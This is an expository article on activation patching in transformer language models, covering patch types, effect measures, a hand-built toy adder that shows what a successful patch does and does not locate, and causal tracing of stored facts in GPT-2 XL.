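# Locating numbers inside transformers with activation patching

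## How activation patching works in a transformer

Activation patching is a method for finding which of a neural network's internal states affect its output. An experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of the intermediate values, substitutes them into the same network while it runs on another input, and measures how much the output changes. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand. It suits questions about numbers because changing the numbers in a sum gives two nearly identical prompts with different answers that are easy to check.

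Activation patching takes its logic from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a treatment has its effect. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore acts partly directly and partly through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", their language model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio was 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence but set a single neuron to the value it takes after "man". The resulting change in the ratio was the indirect effect through that neuron. Researchers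 can make this comparison directly because they can run a model on the same sentence with and without the change, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and go without it.

Later work gave the operation other names. Kevin Meng and colleagues called their version causal tracing in their 2022 experiments on stored facts (described below), and Atticus Geiger and colleagues use the term "interchange interventions". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against the term "causal tracing" because some authors use it only for the version that corrupts a prompt with random noise.

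### Inside a decoder-only transformer

The language models in these experiments are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short string of digits. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) mainly studies GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and uses only whole numbers up to 300 because the tokenizer splits larger ones into pieces.

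At every token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and each layer adds two things to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the position's residual vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block, and m(l) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. In GPT-J, both blocks take h(l−1) as input. In many other transformers, the MLP takes h(l−1) + a(l) instead. In both designs, h(l) is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers up to l have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A value added at layer 5 is still there at layer 20 unless something in between subtracts it.

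The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies every position's residual vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the key of every position up to and including t, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position, and the values contain the information it reads. The head averages the values using the weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at t.

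A mask removes every position after t from this calculation, so the states over a token don't depend on the text that follows. Software can therefore compute each token's keys and values once per layer and cache them for later positions to read. A patch changes only the layers after it. If an experimenter overwrites the residual vector over "25" after layer 10, the keys and values at that position change from layer 11 onward, but those in layers 1 to 10 do not. A later position that picked up the number at layer 8 still has its copy. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, found this kind of cut-off in Llama models. When they replaced the states over a prompt's instruction word with those of a different instruction, the answer often changed up to a certain layer and hardly ever beyond it.

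After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's residual vector by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Three runs on one pair of sums

In this example, the donor prompt, which supplies states, is "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" (answer 32). The base prompt, whose run the experimenter alters, is "What is the sum of 14 and 9?" (answer 23). Both follow the question format that Stolfo and colleagues used. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, with the operands in the same places.

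1. In the donor run, the model processes the question about 25 and 7, and the software saves its internal states.
2. In the base run, the model processes the question about 14 and 9 undisturbed, and the experimenter records the logits of "32" and "23".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the base prompt again, but at one chosen site the software writes in the saved donor state. Everything downstream recomputes from there.

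If the output moves toward 32, the state at that site contained information that differs between the two questions. That information could be the operands, the finished sum or a signal to output "32", so a successful patch can mislead researchers about where the model does the addition. Because each patch tests only one site, researchers repeat the patched run at every layer and position and plot the results as a map. With 28 layers, GPT-J needs 280 patched runs for a full map of its residual stream on a ten-token prompt.

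The map shows only what differs between the two prompts. Both questions above are in English and ask for a sum, so a component that recognises English or addition has the same state in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. To look for the operation, Stolfo and colleagues kept the operands and changed the operator ("the sum of 11 and 7" against "the product of 11 and 7"). The same choice arises in letter counting. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) corrupts the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" either by replacing "apple" with "ada", which traces how the model handles the spelling, or by asking for p's, which traces how it handles the request. Both changes raise the correct count from one to two.

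### Kinds of patch, and some neighbouring methods

A whole-state patch replaces the full residual vector at one or more positions and layers. It is the least selective kind of patch because it copies everything in the donor's running total. A component patch replaces only what one attention head, attention block or MLP adds, such as the term m(l) in the equation above, and keeps the rest of the sum from the base run.

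A subspace patch, or clamp, is finer still and replaces only the part of a state that lies along chosen directions. With P as the projection onto those directions, the new state is

h(new) = h(base) + P·(h(donor) − h(base))

A route patch changes what one position reads from another without changing the source position's residual stream. An experimenter might give the final position the donor's cached keys and values for "25" while all other positions continue to read the base's. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related technique, path patching, in which a patch reaches only one later component. Path patching can distinguish A affecting the output through B from A affecting it directly while B only adjusts the strength of the effect; ordinary component patches give the same result in both cases.

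Ablation replaces a state with zeros or its average over a dataset instead of a donor state. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching because ablation disrupts all of a state's functions, including those unrelated to the question being studied. Blocked attention sets a head's attention weight from one position to another to zero. This tests whether the model needs that connection, but doesn't identify what information passes through it.

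Two common methods read a model's internal states without changing the run. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a value from those states. It shows that the value is readable, but Vig and colleagues stress that such a correlation does not connect the states to the model's predictions. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate residual vector to find which token scores highest at that depth.

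### Restoring an answer and breaking one

Many papers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. Putting a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the clean answer, while putting a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the original state was necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda insist that these are different experiments, as the pair of sums illustrates.

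Suppose the question about 25 and 7 is the clean prompt. Restoring only the first operand in the other run gives the model 25 and 9. If it adds correctly, it outputs 34, so the map shows no recovery of 32. Breaking either operand in the clean run, however, stops the model from outputting 32. When a result needs both inputs, breaking therefore reveals both of them, while restoring reveals only sites after the inputs have been combined. The pattern reverses when components are redundant. If two heads each bring the same operand to the final position and either is sufficient, restoring one head recovers the answer, but breaking one leaves it unchanged.

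Redundancy of this kind is common. Heimersheim and Nanda report that when researchers disable a head, backup components can make up about 70% of its contribution, leaving only 30% of its real effect visible. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that the effect of patching a component and the effect of removing it do not bound each other without further assumptions. The effect of patching depends on the difference between the component's values on the two prompts, while the effect of removal depends on its value on the base prompt.

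If patching a site leaves the output unchanged, the site may still hold the relevant information. Another site may hold it too, or the measure may be too coarse to detect the patch's effect. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, therefore goes too far in taking an unchanged output to mean that the information sits elsewhere. A null result like this needs a positive control, which is the same kind of patch at a place where the model is known to use the value.

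Researchers can also produce the corrupted run without a second prompt. Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, then restored clean states one at a time. This avoids the search for a matching prompt, but it has a drawback for work on numbers. Noise over "25" removes that number without putting another in its place, so there is no second answer for the output to move toward.

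### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the logit difference between the two candidate answers:

LD = logit(32) − logit(23)

Suppose the base run gives "32" a logit of 10 and "23" a logit of 14, so the logit difference (LD) is −4. The donor run gives them 15 and 9, so LD = +6. After a patch, the logits are 12.5 and 11.5, so LD = +1. Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure because components add to the residual stream and the logit difference is roughly linear in it. Probabilities are not linear in the residual stream, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

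To compare patches across prompts, researchers divide by the gap between the unpatched runs. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, write the fraction recovered as

R = (LD(patched) − LD(base)) / (LD(donor) − LD(base))

In the example, R = (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5, which is halfway from one answer to the other. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means a full switch. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness in this measure. A patch that only damages the model may lower the logit for "23" from 14 to 10 and leave the logit for "32" at 10. That gives LD = 0 and R = 0.4, even though the patch carried no information about 32. Looking at the two logits separately shows that only the one for "23" changed.

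The flip rate is the share of prompt pairs on which the patched run gives the donor's answer. With N pairs,

flip rate = (number of pairs where the patched answer is the donor's answer) / N

If patching changes the answer from the base's to the donor's in 150 of 200 pairs, the flip rate is 0.75. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends on a threshold. With the logits above, a patch with R = 0.35 leaves "23" ahead and doesn't count as a flip, while one with R = 0.45 does. To avoid counting broken outputs as flips, Thavarasa and Sukumar count a flip only if the two candidate answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

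Stolfo and colleagues used a version of the indirect effect built from relative changes in probability. Write P for probabilities in the base run and Q for those in the patched run, with d the donor's answer and b the base's:

IE = ½ × ( (Q(d) − P(d)) / P(d) + (P(b) − Q(b)) / Q(b) )

If a patch raises "32" from 0.01 to 0.20 and lowers "23" from 0.60 to 0.30, the two terms are 19 and 1, and IE = 10. If "32" had started from 0.001 and still ended at 0.20, IE would be 100. The change in the output probabilities is nearly identical, but IE is ten times as large because the starting probability is smaller.

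### How the choices change the map

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of these options in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL after either corrupting the prompt with noise or swapping in the other landmark. With noise, the effect of restoring the outputs peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped prompts, the peak was far weaker. Across their settings, the noise peak was two to five times as high.

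The pattern reversed for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, where swapped prompts gave a concentration up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Because neither method consistently gives the sharper concentration, maps made with noise are hard to compare layer by layer with maps made with swapped numbers.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into internal states that never occur in ordinary use. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Heads called Name Movers copy a name to the output, and on clean prompts they place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names preserves this attention pattern with the names' roles exchanged, whereas noise leaves attention split between the two names at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring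 a set of heads that steer the Name Movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only 0.49 after noise.

The choice of measure also affected the results. A search by probability missed a head in the same circuit that works against the right name, because the swapped prompts had already reduced that name's average probability to 0.03, and no patch could lower it by more than that. A search by logit difference found the head. On the factual prompts, the summed effect at the last token of the landmark's name was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens by probability, but 1.22 times by logit difference. For arithmetic, the indirect effect measure used by Stolfo and colleagues gave an extremely sharp peak, which Zhang and Nanda attribute to tiny starting probabilities in the denominator. Their criticism applies more to the peak's height than to its location,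 since Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with log probabilities.

Experimenters also choose how many layers to restore at once. Meng and colleagues patched windows of adjacent MLPs. Using the same noise corruption and probability measure, Zhang and Nanda found that patching a window gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, so the result should be attributed to the whole window rather than its middle layer. They generally recommended swapping prompts where possible and measuring logit differences. Different measures do sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) found the same heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with two quite different measures.

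Researchers now follow most of that advice and choose the donor more carefully. Thavarasa and Sukumar gave three open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", with worked examples and a number to judge. The base prompt has a number above 5, so its answer is "dog". An ordinary donor has a number of 5 or less, so its answer is "cat". In Qwen3-8B, patching from such a donor at the final position flipped at least 95% of answers at every layer from 23 on. Taken alone, this result makes those layers look alike.

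Donors with the rule reversed split that stretch of layers. In one such donor, small numbers mean "dog" and the number is small, so its answer is "dog", the same as the base's. Yet in Gemma-3-4B, copying its state at layer 22 into the base run changed the output to "cat" nearly every time. The state at that layer evidently held that the condition was false, and the base prompt's rule then turned "false" into "cat". At layer 23, the same patch had no effect, while a donor with a large number and a reversed rule, which had done nothing at layer 22, flipped 99% of answers. From that layer on, the state held the answer word.

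Thavarasa and Sukumar also illustrate the controls used in a modern study. They kept only models that got at least 85% of the prompts right, and only items where the model answered all four versions correctly. Patching in states from unrelated prompts flipped about 4% of answers. They also trained a subspace patch that switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly on held-out prompts but flipped at most 1.3% of answers when the words were "fox" and "owl". A direction found by an optimiser can therefore pass the test it was trained for and still be weak evidence of a general mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise recommends combining patches with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts and patches of unrelated states.

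Patching one site at a time, even with more controls of this sort, cannot show whether the measured effect of one head still holds after another head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) test this in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* They measure the logit difference with neither head changed, with each changed while the other stays fixed, and with both changed. If the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, each head's effect holds whether or not the other has changed. This was nearly true for pairs of heads in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small. The typical discrepancy was 2.6% of the later head's effect, though in the median run the worst single case reached 17%. The effects of patching operands probably don't add in this way. In the pair of sums above, a correct adder answers 34 if only the 25 is patched in, 21 if only the 7 is,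 and 32 only if both are.

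## What a successful patch does and does not locate: a toy adder

In a trained model, nobody knows in advance where the addition happens, so it is hard to check whether a patch has found the place. In a model built by hand, the place is known. The adder described here is a hand-built illustration, not a trained model, and its answers follow from its construction.

The toy adder has a precedent in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which explains its method using an imaginary network that adds three digits and may add the first two before it adds the third. If one location holds the sum of the first two, copying its state from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is neither run's original answer. But copying a location that held 4 and 5 separately would also give 12. The same ambiguity appears with only two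 digits.

### The adder and its patches

The prompt is "3 + 4 =", and the numbers 0 to 18 are single tokens. Each position's residual vector has five blocks of slots. One holds the token, and the other four start empty and are for a first operand, a second operand, a sum and an output. Numbers are one-hot coded, so a block has one slot per number, with a 1 in the slot for the number it holds and 0 everywhere else.

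All the work happens at the "=" position, in three layers:

- Layer 1 has two attention heads. Head 1 copies the first digit into the first-operand block at "=", and head 2 copies the second digit into the second-operand block. They find the digits by position.
- Layer 2 has an MLP with 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits. The neuron for digits i and j computes max(0, a_i + b_j − 1), where a_i and b_j are slots in the two operand blocks. This is 1 if the operands are i and j, and 0 otherwise. The neuron adds its value to slot i + j of the sum block.
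- Layer 3 has an MLP that multiplies the sum block by 10 and adds the result to the output block, from which the unembedding takes the logits.

For "3 + 4 =", only the neuron for 3 and 4 fires. Slot 7 of the sum block fills, and "7" gets a logit of 10 while every other number gets 0. The addition takes place only in layer 2.

The table lists the answers after patching the base prompt "3 + 4 =" from two donors. The donor "3 + 2 =" differs from the base in one operand and the result, while "5 + 2 =" differs in both operands but has the same result.

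| What the patch replaces | Donor "3 + 2 =" (5) | Donor "5 + 2 =" (7) |
|---|---|---|
| State over the first operand, before layer 1 | 7 | 9 |
| State over the first operand, after layer 1, 2 or 3 | 7 | 7 |
| State over the second operand, before layer 1 | 5 | 5 |
| State over the second operand, after layer 1, 2 or 3 | 7 | 7 |
| State at "=", before layer 1 | 7 | 7 |
| State at "=", after layer 1, 2 or 3 | 5 | 7 |
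| Output of head 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Output of head 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Output of both heads | 5 | 7 |
| Output of the layer-2 MLP | 5 | 7 |
| Output of the layer-3 MLP | 5 | 7 |

With the donor "3 + 2", patching the whole state at "=" after layer 1 gives 5, even though no sum exists anywhere in the model yet. The patched state contains a 3 and a 2, which layer 2 of the base run then adds. Patching after layers 2 and 3 also works, so a map of the final position shows an unbroken run of successes that starts when the operands arrive, one layer before the sum is computed.

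Patches over the second operand show the opposite pattern, working before layer 1 and failing after it. Together, the two patterns suggest a handover at layer 1, but they don't show that the addition happens there. The digit also remains in the state after the patches stop working. The state over "4" has a 4 in its token block after every layer, and a probe would read it without error, but no component uses it after layer 1. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the same point by constructing a small network in which a probe finds information that has no causal role.

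Patching components does not show which one does the addition either. Head 2, the layer-2 MLP and the layer-3 MLP each turn the answer into 5 when patched alone, although they copy, add and print respectively. Heimersheim and Nanda use their own toy circuit to explain that a component's output saved from the donor run already reflects everything upstream of it in that run. In the adder, the layer-3 output carries a 5 because layer 2 computed a 5 in the donor run. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, and add that "it does not consider what computations they perform".

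### Donors with the same answer

The prompts "3 + 4" and "5 + 2" form an equal-answer pair. A site that holds the result contains 7 in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. A site that holds one operand has different contents in the two runs, so patching it from the second run into the first changes the sum. Patching head 1 replaces the 3 with 5, and the answer becomes 5 + 4 = 9. Patching head 2 replaces the 4 with 2, and the answer becomes 3 + 2 = 5. This is strong evidence that each head carries one operand, because neither 9 nor 5 is the answer to either prompt, and a patch that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce exactly these sums.

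The test works only if the operands are patched one at a time. Patching both heads together carries over both the 5 and the 2, so the answer is 7, just as it is when the patched site holds the finished sum. The same happens when the whole state at "=" is patched after layer 1. So an unchanged answer from an equal-answer donor could mean that the site holds the result, holds both operands, or is unused. The donor "3 + 2" serves as the positive control, because a site must be in use if patching it from this donor produces 5. The experiments on two-number sums in trained models, described below, use equal-answer pairs in this way.

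Both MLPs leave the answer at 7, so equal-answer pairs cannot tell the layer that adds from the layer that prints.

### Holding one part fixed

An experimenter can separate the effects of the two MLPs by patching one component while freezing another, which means holding it at its base value. Suppose the experimenter patches in the layer-2 output from the donor "3 + 2" and freezes the layer-3 output. The answer stays at 7, so layer 2 affects the answer only through layer 3.

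Next, the patch replaces head 2's output so that "=" holds a 3 and a 2, while the layer-2 output, which holds a 7, stays frozen. The answer again stays at 7. It would have been 5 if layer 3 had added the operands itself. Layer 3 could read the operand copies from the residual stream, but it doesn't use them.

Kadu and colleagues apply terms from mediation analysis to these quantities in patching. Patching a component and letting everything downstream recompute measures its total effect. Patching it while holding a downstream component fixed measures a controlled direct effect. Head 2 has a large total effect, since patching it changes 7 to 5, but no direct effect when layer 2 is frozen.

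Path patching makes such tests systematic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate it with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out in full, with a separate copy of the input for every path, the network computes

G = f1( f0(x3) + x2 ) + f0(x1) + x0

In an ordinary run, all four copies are the same. The experimenter gives the donor's input to x3 alone to test the path through both layers, and to x2 to test whether f1 uses the raw input directly. In the adder, head 2's copy of the operand likewise has four possible routes to the logits, and only the route through both MLPs changes the answer. The other three go through the layer-2 MLP alone, through the layer-3 MLP alone, or straight to the unembedding.

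Researchers often score single connections instead of whole paths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, defines the effect of the connection from component i to component j as

s(i→j) = M(normal run) − M(run with only that connection replaced)

where M is a measure such as the logit difference. With M = logit(7) − logit(5), the adder's normal run on "3 + 4" has M = 10. Replacing what head 2 sends to the layer-2 MLP gives M = −10, so that connection scores 20. The connection from head 2 to the layer-3 MLP scores 0. The automated method ACDC works backwards from the output and removes every connection whose score falls below a threshold. On the adder it would recover the right chain, with no label on any link to show which one adds.

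Trained networks rarely have such clean chains. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated text) in a small two-layer transformer. The simplest set of paths explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%.

Kadu and colleagues also show why single patches can leave a mechanism undetermined, however many of them a researcher runs. Summarise the outputs of an upstream and a downstream component by the numbers a and b, and suppose that b recomputes to m·a + c whenever a changes. Patching the upstream component reaches only states on the line b = m·a + c. Patching the downstream one leaves a at its original value a0. The expression

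(a − a0)(b − m·a − c)

is zero in all of these states. Any theory of how the two components combine can therefore include any multiple of it without changing one prediction about single patches. Joint patches reach states where the expression is not zero, and freezing does so too unless m = 0.

Single patches carry no information about the interaction in the idealised case. They carried some in all 185 runs on three trained models, but in 171 of those runs the interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patches. These figures measure how well each design could detect such an interaction, not whether the models contain one.

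### What later positions have already read

The adder's failed patches over the second operand follow from the order in which a transformer computes things. Write h_j(l) for the residual vector at position j after layer l. Leaving out normalisation and position encoding, the keys and values at that position are

k_j(l) = W_K(l) · h_j(l−1)  and  v_j(l) = W_V(l) · h_j(l−1)

Overwriting h_j(m) changes the keys and values at position j only from layer m + 1 up. The state h_t(m) at a later position t therefore stays the same, including any information that attention copied from j to t in layers up to m.

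Patching an operand's position after layer m thus tests whether any later layer reads information there that affects the answer. The depth at which such patches stop working shows where the last such reading happens. In the adder, this is one layer before the addition, but another model could read an operand at layer 5 and use it at layer 25.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, found this cut-off in three language models. They asked the models for the capital of Italy and replaced the states over "Italy" with states over "France" from another prompt. Replacing the states in the lower layers changed the answer to "Paris", but replacing them in roughly the top third of the layers left it as "Rome".

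Their experiments on sums and differences of single digits, using the mathematical model Llemma-7B, suggest that arithmetic depends on earlier positions until later in the network. When they stopped updating the earlier tokens' states halfway up the network, accuracy hardly changed. The stale states still contained the operands, so later layers could still read them. When they scrambled the states instead, accuracy held up only if the scrambling was confined to about the top 10% of the layers. This is weaker evidence than swapping one number for another, because scrambled vectors may also disturb attention in ways that a missing operand would not.

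Patching the position that reads information can mislead, because if an experimenter restores its state too early, it reads the corrupted source again in later layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies a 28-layer encoder that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. The model takes each option's score from a marker token in front of it. After the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one version of the model followed the name in 66.9% of cases. Blocking attention from the markers to their own names in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16.2%. Restoring the markers' clean states undid the effect of the swap only from layer 16, when most of the reading was over. Patching the descriptions restored nothing. Taken alone, the patching results would point to the markers from layer 16 up, but the error enters through the markers' attention to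 the names, which begins in lower layers.

### Patching before and during generation

A patch that leaves the first output token alone may still change a later one. Suppose the adder, having printed the sum, also prints the second operand as a check, so that "3 + 4 =" yields "7 4". A third attention head, in layer 2, does this. It works only at the newly printed sum, where it takes the operand from the cache and writes it to the output block. With "3 + 2 =" as the donor, the results are:

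| Patch | Printed tokens |
|---|---|
| State over the second operand, before layer 1 | 5 2 |
| State over the second operand, after layer 1 | 7 2 |
| State over the second operand, after layer 2 | 7 4 |
| State at "=", after layer 1, 2 or 3 | 5 4 |
| Layer-1 keys and values over the second operand, edited after the prompt | 7 4 |
| Layer-2 keys and values over the second operand, edited after the prompt | 7 2 |
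| Last position after layer 3, overwritten on every forward pass | 5 5 |

The output "7 2" shows the confound most clearly. When the patch comes after layer 1, head 2 has already copied the 4 to "=", but the layer-2 keys and values are still to be computed from the patched state, so the new head reads a 2. Someone who recorded only the first token would conclude that the patch had failed.

The model does not recompute the prompt's positions after processing them, so changing the residual vector over "4" at that point does nothing. An experimenter who wants to change what later tokens read must edit the cached keys and values directly. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) do this in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* to influence a model's style of reasoning, editing the cache in every layer once, after the prompt. These edits do not build up from one layer to the next because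 no layer transforms the stored entries again, whereas a change to the residual stream passes through every layer above it.

According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), an edit to the last prompt position persists only if it can affect a key or value that later steps will read. A patch after the final layer can't do this because no layer remains to compute a key or value. It can still have a lasting effect indirectly, by changing the next token, which becomes part of the text that the model continues.

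The output "5 5" in the table comes from a programming mistake. With a cache, each generation step processes only one new position, which is also the last one. A patch set to overwrite the last position on every pass therefore replaces each new token's state with the donor's saved "=" state. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) avoids this by patching only while the model processes the prompt. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) instead recomputes the whole sequence without a cache, so that all keys and values above the patch come from the patched states.

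Even a correct edit to an operand's cache entry can come too late to change the answer. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), the model must choose an action based on a field in the prompt, such as an order's status. By the time it has processed the prompt, punctuation marks and line breaks after the field already hold the conclusion in their own keys and values. Changing the field's entry does not update those copies, and the decision recovers only when the patch covers many of the tokens that follow. In the adder, the "=" position already holds the sum by the end of the prompt, so no later edit to the entry for "4" can change the 7.

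Transplanting cache entries also leaves open whether they contain an input or a result. In one experiment in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model had to recall a number A and add a given number X to it. The prompt included 100 dots as room for hidden computation. The researchers transplanted only the dots' keys and values between prompts with the same X and different A. The donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of tokens, and it became the output in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carry something the model uses. But because X was the same in both prompts, transplanting the donor's A would lead to the same answer as transplanting its A + X, so the experiment cannot show which one the dots contain.

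### Replacing every position at one layer

Patching single positions may give partial results, but replacing the residual vectors at all positions at once always produces the donor's next-token prediction. Every layer above m takes its input only from h_1(m), …, h_t(m), so if all of these vectors come from the donor run, the same weights process the same numbers. This is true for every m, so the patch's success does not locate the number.

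Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. Their donor prompt was "What is the capital of Australia?" and their base prompt was "What language is spoken in France?". At each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, they replaced the base's residual vectors with the donor's. The model answered "Canberra" every time, and its output distribution was identical to the donor's (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of exactly zero). The result was the same at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

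Qasim and colleagues wanted to show that the residual stream determines everything in the cache, and the result suits that purpose. It can't show where the model knows about Canberra, because the patch would work equally well at every layer from the embeddings up. It is a good check on patching software, because any divergence above rounding error points to a bug or to some state that the patch missed.

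The guarantee covers only the next token. The extended adder prints "5 2" if the donor's states replace those at all positions after layer 1, but "5 4" if the replacement happens after layer 2. By then, the model has already cached the layer-2 keys and values from the base prompt, and the patch doesn't change them.

Patching the whole state at the final position is equally trivial after the last layer. It is certain to succeed there because the unembedding receives only that vector. The informative part of a map of these patches across layers is the depth at which they start to succeed, but the adder shows that even this depth may only mark where the operands arrive.

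### Tests for a carrier, a computing site and a readout

Freezing showed that the adder's layer 3 gets its information from layer 2, but it did not prove what that information is. In a second adder, the layer-2 MLP only copies the two operands into fresh blocks, and the layer-3 MLP reads the copies, looks up their sum and writes it to the output. Here layer 2 is a carrier and the addition happens in layer 3, yet every entry in the first table and the results of both freezing tests are the same as before.

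The two adders respond differently when a patch replaces only part of the layer-2 output. With "3 + 4" as the base and "5 + 2" as the donor, the copying adder answers 9 if the patch changes the directions for the first operand and 5 if it changes those for the second. Patching any set of directions leaves the original adder's answer unchanged, because its layer-2 output is the same vector for both sums, with a single 1 in slot 7.

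In a carrier of operands, an experimenter can therefore change one operand and leave the other unchanged. At a computing site, the experimenter can do this in the input, but can change only the result in the output. A component whose input and output both contain the result is a carrier of the result.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran this kind of before-and-after test on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" to find out whether it computes the answer at the last token or copies it there from elsewhere. They first patched whole states, replacing the last position's state after layer 15 in a question about five days after Thursday with the state from "two days after Monday". In 81% of such cases, the model gave the answer for the donor's number of days and the base's starting day, which is Saturday in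 this example. At that depth, the last position was carrying the number of days but had not yet received the starting day.

They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that patching only those directions changes one chosen quantity. Just before the layer-18 MLP, they could replace the starting day in 98.7% of held-out pairs and the number of days in 98.5%. Just after it, they could replace the answer in 98.3%, but were much less able to change the inputs separately. This is good evidence that the MLP combines the two inputs. Directions found by an optimiser can be artefacts, but the search's success before the MLP serves as a positive control for its failure after it. The result is less clear for plain sums, where the search isolated each operand in only 62% to 64% of pairs before the MLP, against 97% for the sum after it.

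Replacing weights gives a different kind of evidence for a computing site. *Weight Patching* warns that a component may matter in ordinary patching because it gathers or amplifies signals made elsewhere. Its method keeps the input fixed and copies a component's weights from a specially trained version of the same model. Suppose the first adder has a twin whose layer 2 looks up the difference between two digits instead of their sum. Copying the twin's heads or its layer-3 MLP into the adder changes nothing, but copying its layer-2 MLP makes the adder answer "3 + 4 =" with 1. The test requires two models that differ in the operation of interest, and it can find only the parts in which they differ. *Weight Patching* applies the method to instruction following, not arithmetic.

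Changing the form of the answer helps distinguish a site that holds a value from a readout, which already favours an output token. A site that holds a value should supply it to a prompt that requires the answer in another form, while a readout should push for its token regardless. Feucht and colleagues took the state that Llama-3.1-8B forms at layer 18 for "6 + 8 =" and patched the relevant directions into questions about months. The model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 stands for when counting on past December, about as reliably as it answers such questions without a patch. The patch did not make it print "14". The layer-18 state thus held a sum that was not yet tied to a token, and later layers converted it into the name of a month.

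## Causal tracing of stored facts

A model that adds two numbers can read both from the prompt, but to continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it has to get the answer from its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to look for the layers that supply such answers. They did not study numerical facts such as birth years, which are discussed below.

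### Noise and restoration in GPT-2 XL

Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and their sample was 1,000 statements that it completes correctly. On the undisturbed prompts, the correct word had an average probability of 27.0%. The researchers then added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. Over ten draws of noise per prompt, the average fell to 8.47%. In a third run they kept the noise and restored the clean state at one position and layer. With P for the probability of the correct word, the two measures are

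total effect = P(clean run) − P(noised run)

indirect effect = P(noised run with one state restored) − P(noised run)

The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state recovered a large part of it at two sites. The early site is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, and recovery there peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15. The late site is in the last layers at the final token of the prompt.

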